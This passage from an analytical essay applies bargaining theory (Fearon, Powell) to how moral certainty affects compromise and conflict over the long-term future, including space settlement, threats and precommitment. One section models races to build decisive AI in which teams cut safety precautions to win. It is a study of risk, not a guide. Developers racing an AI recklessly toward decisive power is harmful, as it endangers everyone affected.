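Moral conviction reached through reflection could also plausibly make people less willing to compromise. Someone who reflects and concludes that she has discovered an objective moral truth will hold the kind of belief that tends to go with strong conviction. If moral realism is true, successful reflection should produce many people like her. Even if she reached her view calmly, she has a reason to regard her opponents as mistaken and a compromise as a moral loss.

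Reflection can also turn a preference into a moral matter. A person might eat meat without thinking about it, believe that killing is wrong, and then notice that the two conflict. Psychologists call this ordinary kind of moral reasoning "moral piggybacking", because a new moral attitude rides on an old one. Studies support piggybacking less consistently than they support the role of emotion, but it shows how reflection could give a person more moral convictions.

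The answer probably depends on what people conclude when they reflect. Those who conclude that reasonable people can disagree, or that they chose their own values, should have less trouble compromising than the people with strong convictions in these studies. Those who extend one moral principle to every part of life may have at least as much trouble. To find out, researchers would need to measure credence and conviction separately, before and after a long period of reflection, and then offer people real deals with their opponents.

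Victoria shows why they would need both measures. Suppose reflection makes her certain that the meat industry is a terrible wrong. She might value her deal with Paul more, because it spares animals whose suffering now matters more to her. Or she might decide that she can't reward him for giving up something he should never have done. Her credence would be the same in both cases, but she would keep the deal only in the first.

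## When would a failed bargain lead to conflict over the long-term future?

If Victoria calls off her deal because she can't bear to reward Paul, they both go back to living as they did before. Each is worse off by their own standard than they would have been with the deal, but neither has attacked the other. The last of the five premises, that conflict follows when bargains fail, is therefore too strong. Whether conflict follows depends on what the two sides can do to each other without a deal.

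### What people do without a deal

When a bargain fails, sometimes each side acts separately. If the two morally certain groups choosing between pure and mixed use don't reach an agreement, each misses out on 40 points but keeps control of its own resources.

When a bargain fails, the two sides sometimes waste effort working against each other. Without their deal, Rebecca and Christopher spend $1,000 each on campaigns that cancel out. Tomasik suggests several reasons why opponents rarely agree to cancel such spending. The less effective side may not want to admit it. The work may not cancel exactly, since Planned Parenthood, for example, both lobbies and provides services to patients. Some donors may give mainly to show whose side they are on.

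Force and threats are the most destructive possibility. They require that one side can seize or destroy something the other values, and that something prevents the two from settling the matter with smaller losses.

### Why there is usually something to agree on

Political scientists have long asked why two sides would fight rather than bargain. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that war harms both sides, so whatever its outcome, both would have done better to agree to that outcome without fighting.

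Suppose sides A and B both want as much as possible of something worth 1 in total, such as a territory. If they fight, A has a 0.6 chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting.

- A expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, so it will accept any share above 0.5.
- B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so it will let A have anything up to 0.7.

Both sides would rather accept any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 than fight. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range. The range exists even if both sides are completely certain of their opposed values.

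Now suppose that each side has a credence of 0.2 in the other's view, and that fighting still lowers each side's score by 0.1. A share of x is now worth 0.8x + 0.2(1 − x) to A, because B might put the rest to good use. Winning everything instead of nothing now raises A's score by only 0.6, instead of 1. The loss from fighting is then a sixth of what is at stake instead of a tenth, so A will accept a share as low as 0.6 − 0.17 = 0.43. By the same reasoning, B will let A have up to 0.77.

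| Credence each side has in the other's view | Lowest share A will accept | Highest share B will let A have |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Losing their moral uncertainty narrows the range of deals both sides would accept. Some deals remain, but other problems, such as disagreement about who would win a conflict, can then rule them out more easily. Suppose A thinks its chance of winning is 0.75, while B puts A's chance at 0.5. If both are certain of their values, A wants a share of at least 0.65 and B will give it at most 0.6, so they fight. If each has a credence of 0.2 in the other's view, A will accept 0.58 and B will offer up to 0.67, so they can still agree.

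Reflection could also narrow the range if it made the prize seem more important. Fearon measures the costs of fighting relative to what each side could gain. If both sides came to think the prize was ten times as important, these relative costs would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, and only shares between 0.59 and 0.61 would suit them both.

### Prizes that lose their value when divided

Fearon assumes that neither side would rather gamble on getting everything than take half for certain. Some values don't fit this assumption. Suppose both sides are certain, and the value of a share is the square of its size. A still expects 0.5 from fighting, but it now needs a share of about 0.71 to match that, because 0.71 squared is about 0.5. B needs about 0.55. The two shares add up to more than the whole, so no split satisfies both sides.

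A little moral doubt doesn't help here. If each side has a credence of 0.2 in the other's view, A needs 0.75 and B needs 0.62. Each side gives some weight to both views, and sharing does badly under both, so a split looks even worse to them. B would avoid the fight only if its credence in A's view reached about 0.375, and it would then rather surrender everything.

The two sides could still avoid fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that a war is a kind of lottery that also causes damage. The two sides could instead draw lots, similar to Ord's coin toss, with a 60 percent chance that A gets everything. A would expect 0.6 and B 0.4, so each would do better than by fighting.

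Powell applies the same argument to goods that can't be divided. He compares disputes over them to a legal dispute that both parties would rather settle by arbitration than in court. Arbitration saves them money only if the loser can't go to court anyway. Fearon's example of such a good is the Spanish throne, and the quarrel over which prince should take it led to the Franco-Prussian War. The two candidates could in theory have taken turns, but this would have broken so many conventions that probably nobody suggested it. Fearon therefore doubts that the nature of a good is usually what prevents people from sharing it. He notes that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

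Reflection could make such solutions easier or harder to accept. Someone who asks why she wants a holy place may find that she only needs access to it on certain days. But if she concludes that the place is sacred, she may refuse to take turns or draw lots, as some participants in the Israeli and Palestinian experiments reacted angrily to offers of money.

### When one side can't tell how sure the other is

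Fearon gives private information as one reason sides fail to find bargains, even if bargains usually exist. Each side knows things about its strength and willingness to fight that it can gain by concealing or exaggerating. A side's moral certainty can also be private information.

Suppose again that value is linear and that A, which is certain of its own view, makes a single demand that B must accept or fight. If B is also certain of its own view, it will accept any demand up to 0.7. If B still has a credence of one third in A's view, it will accept up to 0.9. A doesn't know whether B is certain, so it can either safely demand 0.7 or demand 0.9 and risk a war that it values at 0.5. Demanding 0.9 is better for A in expectation if A thinks B is more likely than not to have doubts, but they will fight if B is in fact certain.

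B could announce that its doubts are gone, but A has no reason to believe this, because B would gain from saying it even if it were untrue. Fearon gives the example of July 1914, when Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. To make a threat believable, a side has to do something that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising its army, which can itself bring war closer.

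Reflection is therefore most likely to lead to conflict when it is uneven and hard to observe. If both sides knew that B had become certain, A would demand 0.7 and B would accept, so they would avoid conflict. A would get 0.2 less than it could when B had doubts.

Other secrets, such as what an army can do, have nothing to do with values. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence, but it couldn't prove this to the Russians without revealing its plans. Neither government could have learned the other's military strength through moral reflection.

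### When neither side can rely on a promise

Fearon's other main answer is that a deal may suit both sides but give one of them a reason to break it. This can happen when attacking first is a great advantage. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does. If both sides are certain of their values, A needs a share of at least 0.65 to keep the peace, but B will let A have at most 0.55, so no split is safe. If each side has a credence of 0.2 in the other's view, A needs only 0.58 and B will allow up to 0.62, so they would both accept a share of 0.6 for A.

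In this case, losing their doubts would cause a war. Repeated dealings might sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but they may not prevent war here, because a side that suffers a surprise attack may never get the chance to retaliate. But Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often large enough to rule out every stable deal. Even in 1914, leaders who thought attackers had a great advantage didn't believe it made war inevitable.

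A shift in power can cause a war too. Suppose two sides, A and B, share an income of 1 a year and value each year's income 5 percent less than the previous year's, so the income from all years is worth 20 in total. A war would cost each side 2 and give the winner all the income from then on. This year each side has a 0.5 chance of winning, but from next year A's chance will be 0.6.

1. If B attacks now, it expects half of 20, minus 2, which is 8.
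2. If B waits, it will expect only 0.4 × 20 − 2 = 6 from a war next year, so A can push it down to an income worth that much.
3. Even if A lets B have the whole of this year's income, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.95 × 6 = 6.7 to B.

B therefore attacks, although both sides would prefer a permanent equal split worth 10 to each. A would promise such a split now, but B knows that A will have a reason to demand more next year. Moral uncertainty makes little difference here, because B would still attack even with a credence of 0.2 in A's view.

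Powell traces several kinds of conflict, including coups and civil wars, to the same mechanism, in which bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the sides together save by not fighting. Public reflection could cause such a shift if it won one side many converts and power depended on numbers. The side that expected to lose the argument would then have a reason to act while it still had supporters.

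Powell adds that even a stable peace may take too many resources to keep. Suppose two equally strong sides each hold half of a prize worth 1, but each has to spend 0.15 guarding its half. Peace is then worth 0.35 to each side. If each side would lose 0.1 by fighting and the winner would no longer need guards, war is worth 0.4 to each.

### Races for decisive power

In Tomasik's example, ecologists and welfarists are racing to build an AI that would give the winner control of the future. The loser could not retaliate later, so the race combines a huge shift in power with an enormous advantage to finishing first. Even if neither side attacks the other, both may build the AI less carefully to finish sooner.

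*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this danger. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how careful to be. Caution slows a team down but makes its AI less likely to cause a disaster if it wins. The model also includes "enmity", which is how much worse a team considers a rival's success than its own. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

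A team that is certain of its own values and sees nothing good in its rival's has an enmity of 1. If it instead has a credence of 0.2 in the rival's view, and a disaster would be worthless on both views, it values the rival's success a quarter as much as its own, so its enmity is 0.75. The table applies the model's formulas to two teams when capability can vary as much as caution.

| Credence in the rival's view | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
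|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| One third | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Doubt lowers the risk in every column, and lowers it most when the teams know least about their capabilities. The model is very simple, but it is plausible that a team would take fewer risks to beat a rival if it thought the rival's victory might turn out well.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams were safest when nobody knew anyone's capability. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this, finding that teams may compete less if they learn they are far apart in capability but may take more risks if they learn they are close. It also finds that races are generally at least as dangerous, and often more so, when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

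People can race recklessly without disagreeing about morality. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress but accumulated risk, and falling behind drove participants towards it. More doubt about values wouldn't remove that pressure if teams were racing for money or prestige.

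### Dividing space and checking on distant neighbours

If nobody wins a decisive race, several groups may spread into space. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) discusses the philosopher Émile P. Torres's argument that the prospect of catastrophic wars between distant civilisations is serious enough to justify extreme caution about space exploration. *Space settlement and the time of perils* suggests that distance might instead help keep the peace. Bolivia and Bhutan don't fight, presumably because they have so little to do with each other, and barriers such as the Amazon may have reduced conflict in South America by depriving countries of reasons to fight.

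The risk of conflict depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. If A's chance of winning were 0.5 when it attacked and 0.7 when it defended, any share between 0.4 and 0.8 would be safe, a range twice as wide as the original. But strong defences would also make the first division matter more. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* points out that groups could hold their original star systems indefinitely if those systems were easy enough to defend. The most dangerous time might then be just before settlement, when a small head start could decide who owned a galaxy for billions of years. Some people therefore want to agree on a division early.

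Groups that had already spread out would struggle to talk to, let alone inspect, each other. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light-years across. Delegates from the edge would need 55 million years to get there, and news of the decisions would take just as long to return. Even if the groups stayed in contact for a trillion years, they could hold only about 10,000 rounds of talks. Between rounds, some could secretly arm or come to hold different values.

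Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) is more optimistic about treaties made while the parties are still close together. Two countries could program all their military and police AI systems to obey a treaty, as long as each could verify the other's systems. This would address the commitment problem even if the countries were certain of opposed values, and both might want it to avoid the losses from war. The same essay warns that people may one day be able to give themselves unshakeable certainty. A religious believer could ensure that no evidence would ever change her mind, and she would permanently lose whatever restraint her doubts had given her.

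### Threats

A threat differs from a struggle over a prize because the person making it deliberately worsens what happens without a deal. In Fearon's model, if A could raise B's loss without a deal from 0.1 to 0.4, B would give up the whole prize to avoid that loss. The bargaining range would widen, and they might never fight, but B would be much worse off than if A could not make the threat.

If B refuses, A may carry out the threat, perhaps to make its next one believable. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that threats could destroy much of the future's value even if they are rarely carried out. On many moral views, bad things count for more than good ones, and some harms may take far fewer resources to produce than the benefits that would make up for them. Suppose that a unit of resources spent on carrying out threats does 50 times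 as much harm as a unit spent well does good. If 1 percent of all resources goes to carrying out threats and the rest is spent well, total value falls from 100 to 49. At 2 percent, it falls just below zero.

Forethought also notes that people with the best values may be the least willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Some groups would expect to gain from making threats, so they might not accept a legal system that reliably prevented them.

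Moral doubt gives some protection against threats. A person with even a small credence that animals matter has a moral reason not to threaten to mistreat them, because she might be doing something terrible. If reflection convinces her that they don't matter at all, that reason disappears. Reflection can also make a victim easier to exploit, since the more certain he is that the harm would be terrible, the more he will give up to prevent it. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't looked into threats in much depth, so their argument better supports taking the danger seriously than any estimate of how likely it is.

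### Does better reasoning prevent fights?

Historical atrocities are weak evidence that certainty itself leads to violence. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, but it defines fanaticism as a combination of dogmatic certainty, hatred of an enemy group and willingness to use any means, so certainty alone isn't enough. The essay also distinguishes fanaticism from strong moral conviction, citing Martin Luther King Jr. as someone with radical views who stayed open to evidence and opposed violence. Fanatics usually become certain by refusing to question a leader or a text, which is nearly the opposite of moral reflection. And people can commit atrocities without much ideology, as one reader of the essay argued about the Mongol conquests.

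Careful reasoning might make people less likely to fight, because it shows how much they would lose by fighting. Many explanations attribute war to mistakes. The historian Geoffrey Blainey blamed moods that made both sides expect victory, and Fearon notes that fully rational people with the same information should agree about their chances of winning. Someone who reasons well about morality may also notice that she is overrating her army. She may think of a lottery or an exchange that nobody had considered, and see that even a victory would waste resources she could have used to promote her values.

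This is a good reason to expect fewer wars that nobody should have wanted. It is a weaker reason to expect fewer wars caused by secrets or broken promises, because in Fearon's models those can lead people to fight even when nobody makes a mistake. In the example of shifting power, B attacks because it has correctly worked out the consequences of waiting.

Learning more can also remove a reason for patience. In the 1930s, Britain made concessions partly because its leaders weren't sure how much Hitler wanted. Powell recounts that after Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they became more confident that he wanted more than they were willing to give. They knew that a war would be terrible, but they now had a clearer idea of what they would have to give up to avoid it.

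## Can a bargain be struck before reflection and survive it?

People who plan to reflect on their values can first agree on how to share power or resources, and then work out what to do with their shares. Hirshleifer's farmers avoid harm in the same way if they trade before the forecast arrives. British leaders in the 1930s had less control over the order of events, because they couldn't choose when they would learn what Hitler wanted. Even when people can agree first, doing so helps only if those who turn out to be in a strong position still keep the agreement.

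### Letting people think while others compete for them

Christiano proposes decoupling deliberation from competition because he worries that competition changes people's values, pushing them to adopt whatever ideas spread best and to become the kind of people who win fights. He uses "deliberation" to mean working out what we want, learning about the world and resolving disagreements, and "competition" to mean activities such as making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars.

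1. Two rivals, Alice and Bob, could stop competing while they work out what they want. But they would also have to stop any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later, which makes a pause very hard to arrange.
2. They could instead keep competing and try to stop the contest from affecting their thinking. At present they can do this only in part. If they compete for years and reflect afterwards, the competition will have changed them.
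3. AI systems that reliably did what their owners intended could compete on their behalf, making money and keeping them safe while they thought at their own pace.
4. Once Alice and Bob knew what they wanted, they could tell their systems how to use the influence they had gained.

This would keep the contest from influencing people's conclusions, but it wouldn't protect the loser from the winner. Christiano notes that Alice and Bob may still be talking when it becomes clear that one of them will be vastly more powerful. By then it is too late to make the early agreement both would have preferred, to treat each other with respect. But if they had hurried to agree on precise terms, they might have had to give up the slow reflection they wanted.

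Christiano suggests that Alice and Bob could quickly make a much smaller agreement. They might promise not to find out who has won until they have settled the details, or promise that, long after the contest, they will divide everything according to a careful prediction of what they would have agreed to without knowing the result. Christiano calls these ideas weird and says he has no real answer to the problem. He is even more worried about persuasion. If Alice and Bob talk while they reflect, each can try to manipulate the other, but if they separate, one may return as an enemy.

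### Deadlines for an early deal

Tomasik thinks the easiest time to divide space among competing factions is before anyone sends out the first self-copying probes. Each faction could receive its own region, or they could all agree on one compromise for every probe to carry. The shared compromise would remove the incentive to cheat by grabbing extra territory, because every probe would build the same thing wherever it landed. But the agreement would last only if the probes' successors kept their goals for billions of years while they learned and changed. Tomasik doubts that anyone could make complex systems that stable.

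The two sides may also need to strike a bargain before they become very rich. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in their essay for Forethought that the same bargaining rule can give very different results before and after people become rich. They use the Nash bargain, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point.

Suppose a homebody and an enthusiast are dividing 1,000 galaxies. The homebody gets 100 points from his first galaxy, which gives him everything he needs for a good life, and 0.01 points from each further one. The enthusiast gets one point from every galaxy. If they bargain while both have nothing, the product of their gains is largest when the homebody takes a single galaxy and the enthusiast takes the rest. If they wait until the homebody already owns one, his good life is no longer at stake, and the same rule splits the remaining 999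 equally.

| When they bargain | Homebody's galaxies | Enthusiast's galaxies | Homebody's score | Enthusiast's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While both have nothing | 1 | 999 | 100 | 999 |
| After the homebody owns one | 500.5 | 499.5 | 105 | 499.5 |

Delaying the meeting leaves the enthusiast with half of what she could have had and gives the homebody only five more points. But if he can count on getting his first galaxy anyway, those five points are a reason for him to delay.

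### A guaranteed share for the smaller camp

The landowners who might become ecologists or welfarists could sign an agreement whose terms depend on what they later learn. Suppose they agree to reflect for five years and then count the two camps. The larger camp will control the land, except for a minimum share that goes to the smaller one. As before, each member scores the square root of the share that goes to her eventual view, and the smaller camp gets nothing if there is no agreement.

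| Share guaranteed to the smaller camp | Expected score on signing | What the larger camp would gain by breaking the deal | A member signs if her chance of joining the larger camp is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | – | – |
| 1 percent | 0.55 | 0.01 | 95 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.63 | 0.05 | 86 percent |
| 25 percent | 0.68 | 0.13 | 79 percent |
| 50 percent | 0.71 | 0.29 | 71 percent |

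Before the count, every member with an even chance of being in the larger camp wants to sign at any of these levels. Afterwards, everyone in the smaller camp wants to keep the deal, but all members of the larger camp would do better without it.

An equal split provides the best insurance but gives the winners the strongest incentive to leave. A 10 percent guarantee provides more than half of the benefit with less than a fifth of that incentive. It also attracts people who already have a fair idea of the result. A member with an 85 percent chance of joining the larger camp would refuse to guarantee a quarter of the land but would agree to a tenth.

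Small guarantees work well here because the first part of the land matters most. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar recommendation for the long-term future, where society could satisfy the most modest views while giving up very little. But people with linear values would get no insurance from such a guarantee.

If the contract gave 10 percent of the land to every minority view, a camp could split into five and claim half, so the guarantee should depend on how many people hold each view or cover all the minorities together. The contract should also say what people may do with their share. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a majority could ban things that it doesn't much care about but a minority values highly. Ten percent of the land would be worth little to the welfarists if the law forbade them to interfere with wildlife.

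### When the winners want to leave

The larger camp might ask to renegotiate, but it could offer nothing that the smaller camp should prefer to the existing bargain, except perhaps a swap. It would be more likely to delay carrying out the bargain, as Italy's Christian Democrats delayed setting up the constitutional court they had helped to design. A rule that both camps must consent to any change gives the smaller camp a veto, but the larger camp may control the officials who are supposed to enforce the rule.

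The landowners could reduce this problem by handing over the guaranteed shares before they start to reflect. They could give a tenth of the land to a trustee for the ecologists and a tenth to a trustee for the welfarists. The remaining eight tenths would go to whichever camp proved larger. The result would match the 10 percent row of the table, but the winners would no longer have to give anything up. To get the last tenth, they would have to take it from someone who already held it, which is usually harder than breaking a promise.

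This arrangement works only if the members know in advance which views need trustees, and if the courts or other means of defence that protect the trustees survive. A camp that gained overwhelming force could still seize the land. If the members expected the trustees to be powerless, they would again have to rely on the winners' willingness to keep their word.

### Should you keep a deal because you would once have wanted it?

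Some decision theorists argue that a rational person would keep such a deal even if nobody could make her. They call the idea updatelessness. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) defines it as acting as you would ideally have committed in advance to act. Unlike ordinary decision-making, this requires you to choose a general rule for what to do rather than a single action, and to choose it without taking account of what you have since observed.

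The usual argument for keeping such a bargain involves a traveller stranded in a desert. A driver will take him to town only if she expects him to pay on arrival. Once in town, he would be better off keeping his money, and a driver who predicts that he will do so will leave him behind. He would therefore bind himself to pay if he could. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) argues that a traveller who simply pays, because he would have wanted to commit to paying, gets the benefit of a binding promise at no extra cost. This works better the more accurately the driver can predict him.

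A community of such people could share their land without courts or trustees. The philosopher Edward McClennen had earlier proposed something similar, which he called resolute choice. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) explains that he thought a person's present and future selves could reach a cooperative arrangement. The paper mainly questions whether people are psychologically capable of this.

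The traveller learns that he has reached town by looking around, but moral reflection can change people's minds without any new observation. Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) gives a closer comparison. In it, a being that wants only paperclips calculates that the millionth digit of pi is odd. Because the digit is odd, this being controls a universe that could produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, a being that wants only staples would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples.

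The staple-lover now asks the paperclip-lover for control of the universe. It argues that both would have agreed to swap places before they knew the digit, since an even chance of 10²⁰ is far better than an even chance of 10¹⁰. Dai doesn't decide whether the paperclip-lover should agree. He asks whether, if it should, it must also honour deals it would have made before it knew that 1 + 1 = 2. One commenter replied that a winner who knows it has won can't gain anything from the swap, and that the loser has no leverage left. The commenter then had second thoughts and admitted to being confused.

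A follow-up post, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, argues that if you now give each answer a 50 percent chance and can program your future behaviour, you would probably want your future self to pay up even after seeing a proof that you lost the bet. The post calls its argument "very speculative and probably confused".

DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* rejects the whole approach. On his view, you today and you tomorrow are separate decision-makers because you will have different evidence. If you can really bind your later self, you should do so when it helps. But merely intending that she act a certain way doesn't oblige her to, any more than endorsing a social norm obliges other people to follow it. A landowner who knows she has won would be deciding what to do with land she now controls, and giving any of it away can't improve her earlier prospects.

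DiGiovanni's argument allows that your later self may share your values. After moral reflection she may not, which gives her even less reason to care what you wanted. A member who was undecided when she signed might become a convinced welfarist and see wilderness as a source of terrible suffering. Defenders of the deal can answer that she signed it to protect whichever values she came to hold, and that the guarantee would have protected the welfarists if they had lost. Whether that answer persuades her depends on whether she still cares about the outcome in which they lost.

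She might also get tired of caring about it. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a trustworthy stranger has tossed a coin and asks you for $100 because it landed tails. If it had landed heads, the stranger would have given you $10,000, but only if you were someone who would pay on tails. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) discusses a version in which the stranger tosses the coin once but asks for the money repeatedly. The winning landowners are in much the same position. Every year they give up the use of part of the land because of an uncertainty that ended long ago.

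These objections are weaker against signed deals than against deals nobody actually made. DiGiovanni notes that someone who has promised to keep a friend's secret will probably keep it even if she could get away with telling, because her conscience would trouble her. Conscience would also help hold landowners to a real agreement, and other people will have relied on it. The desert argument also depends on the driver's ability to predict the traveller. Landowners can't predict one another as well, and a member who privately intends to break the deal may look just like one who would keep it. It seems unwise to make the smaller camp's land depend on everyone accepting a disputed theory of rational choice.

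### Views that nobody has thought of

Suppose a third view appears during the five years. Its supporters think most wild animals have good lives and want many more wild animals to exist. Nobody had considered this view when writing the contract, which names trustees only for the ecologists and the welfarists.

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin study how to treat a commitment when you become aware of a possibility you had never considered. A closed-minded person sticks to the original plan, while an open-minded person follows the plan she should have made at the start if she had known about the new possibility. If the landowners were closed-minded, they would give the third view nothing. If they were open-minded, they would follow the agreement they would have signed if they had thought of all three views, which would probably give the third view a trustee too.

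But other people can take advantage of an open mind. Macé and his co-authors use the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The first driver can predict perfectly what the second will do, and so will swerve if the second is certain to keep going. Now suppose it occurs to the second driver that her opponent may be a reckless type who never swerves. In the example, she should swerve if she thinks the chance of this is more than 10 percent. A sane opponent can exploit that by driving straight at her, which makes her consider the reckless type and swerve.

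Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both best by a person's improved understanding and immune to this sort of manipulation. They prefer the first and accept some exploitation. Among the landowners, a camp could then encourage new views just to reopen the contract. The members could limit the damage by setting aside a fixed reserve for unforeseen views, so that a newcomer's claim would not affect the other guarantees. The landowners would most need to know whether people should be open-minded in this way about their own values, and Macé and colleagues leave that question open.

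### Unfair shares and lasting mistakes

Whoever has power at the time sets the terms of an early agreement. Tomasik accepts that compromises have to reflect power, however unfair that seems. If the European powers had divided the world's future among themselves in 1700, enslaved people would have had no say, and no one would have represented farm animals.

Factions that expect to grow also have a reason to wait. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce the suffering of wild animals is small but could become much larger, so he wouldn't accept poor terms for it now. He compares it to a start-up deciding whether to sell. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and within two years it was worth less than that on the stock market. Waiting is risky, and two factions that both expect to grow may never reach a bargain.

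Other factions may move too quickly. In the game of Chicken, the first driver to throw out her steering wheel wins, and Macé and colleagues worry that similar pressures could lead early AI systems to commit before they had thought carefully. If people believed the first settlement would last billions of years, they would have a strong reason to rush it through.

The parties might also commit to more than they intended. Suppose their contract gives each person's share to whatever she would value after ideal reflection. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* points out that slightly different ways of becoming wise and informed might leave the same person confident of very different values, and that people may commit to a procedure without noticing this. Whoever wrote the procedure would then partly determine which values the shares go to.

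Christiano raises another drawback of his own proposal for secure shares. Competition currently takes influence away from groups that reason badly. If nobody could lose their resources through poor reflection, some groups might devote enormous wealth to projects that no one really likes. He is still comfortable with decoupling on balance, but he would like to keep some of this competitive pressure, perhaps by letting states compete to be good places to live while ruling out war.

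A settlement that people can amend reduces all these dangers but also weakens the protection. If a simple majority can change the terms, the winners will change them after the count, but if every camp has a veto, a mistake that benefits one camp may last forever. The trustees' small shares are a reasonable middle course because they protect each view from losing everything and leave most of the land for people to reallocate as they learn more. Those shares could be permanent even if every other term could be amended.

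### Slower reflection or better trade

People could instead postpone reflection until they are ready to sign, or limit how far it goes. This is the moral equivalent of paying Hirshleifer's well-informed outsider to keep quiet. It would forgo whatever good the reflection might do and be hard to impose on everyone. A member who reflected in secret and worked out what the others would come to believe could negotiate with them knowing more than they did.

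The community would give up less by delaying only the news that destroys the deal, which in the land example is the relative size of the camps. It could encourage private reflection and forbid opinion polls until everyone had signed. But members who discuss their values with opponents will soon guess how large each camp is, and without those discussions they may hear only one side's arguments.

Decisions about space may lose very little of their value if they are delayed. Christiano has guessed that each year of waiting would lose about a billionth of the value at stake, so waiting a thousand years would lose about a millionth. That would leave plenty of time to negotiate, provided that no faction sets off early and claims the nearest stars.

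The other alternative is to let people reflect freely and make it easier for them to trade once they are certain. Better contracts, ways to check that people keep them and help in finding partners would all be useful even if nobody had any doubts left. People who trade after reflection can also use what they have learned, which they would have to guess at if they signed a contract early. But trading later doesn't help people who finish reflecting with nothing the other side wants, such as the smaller camp of landowners.

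An early guarantee would give the smaller camp something to trade. Suppose the ecologists turn out to be the larger camp, and the welfarists' guaranteed tenth of the land contains a marsh full of rare birds. The welfarists could give the ecologists the marsh in return for control of painful parasites across the other nine tenths. Both camps might prefer that to the original division, and the welfarists could refuse any offer that left them worse off than keeping their tenth.
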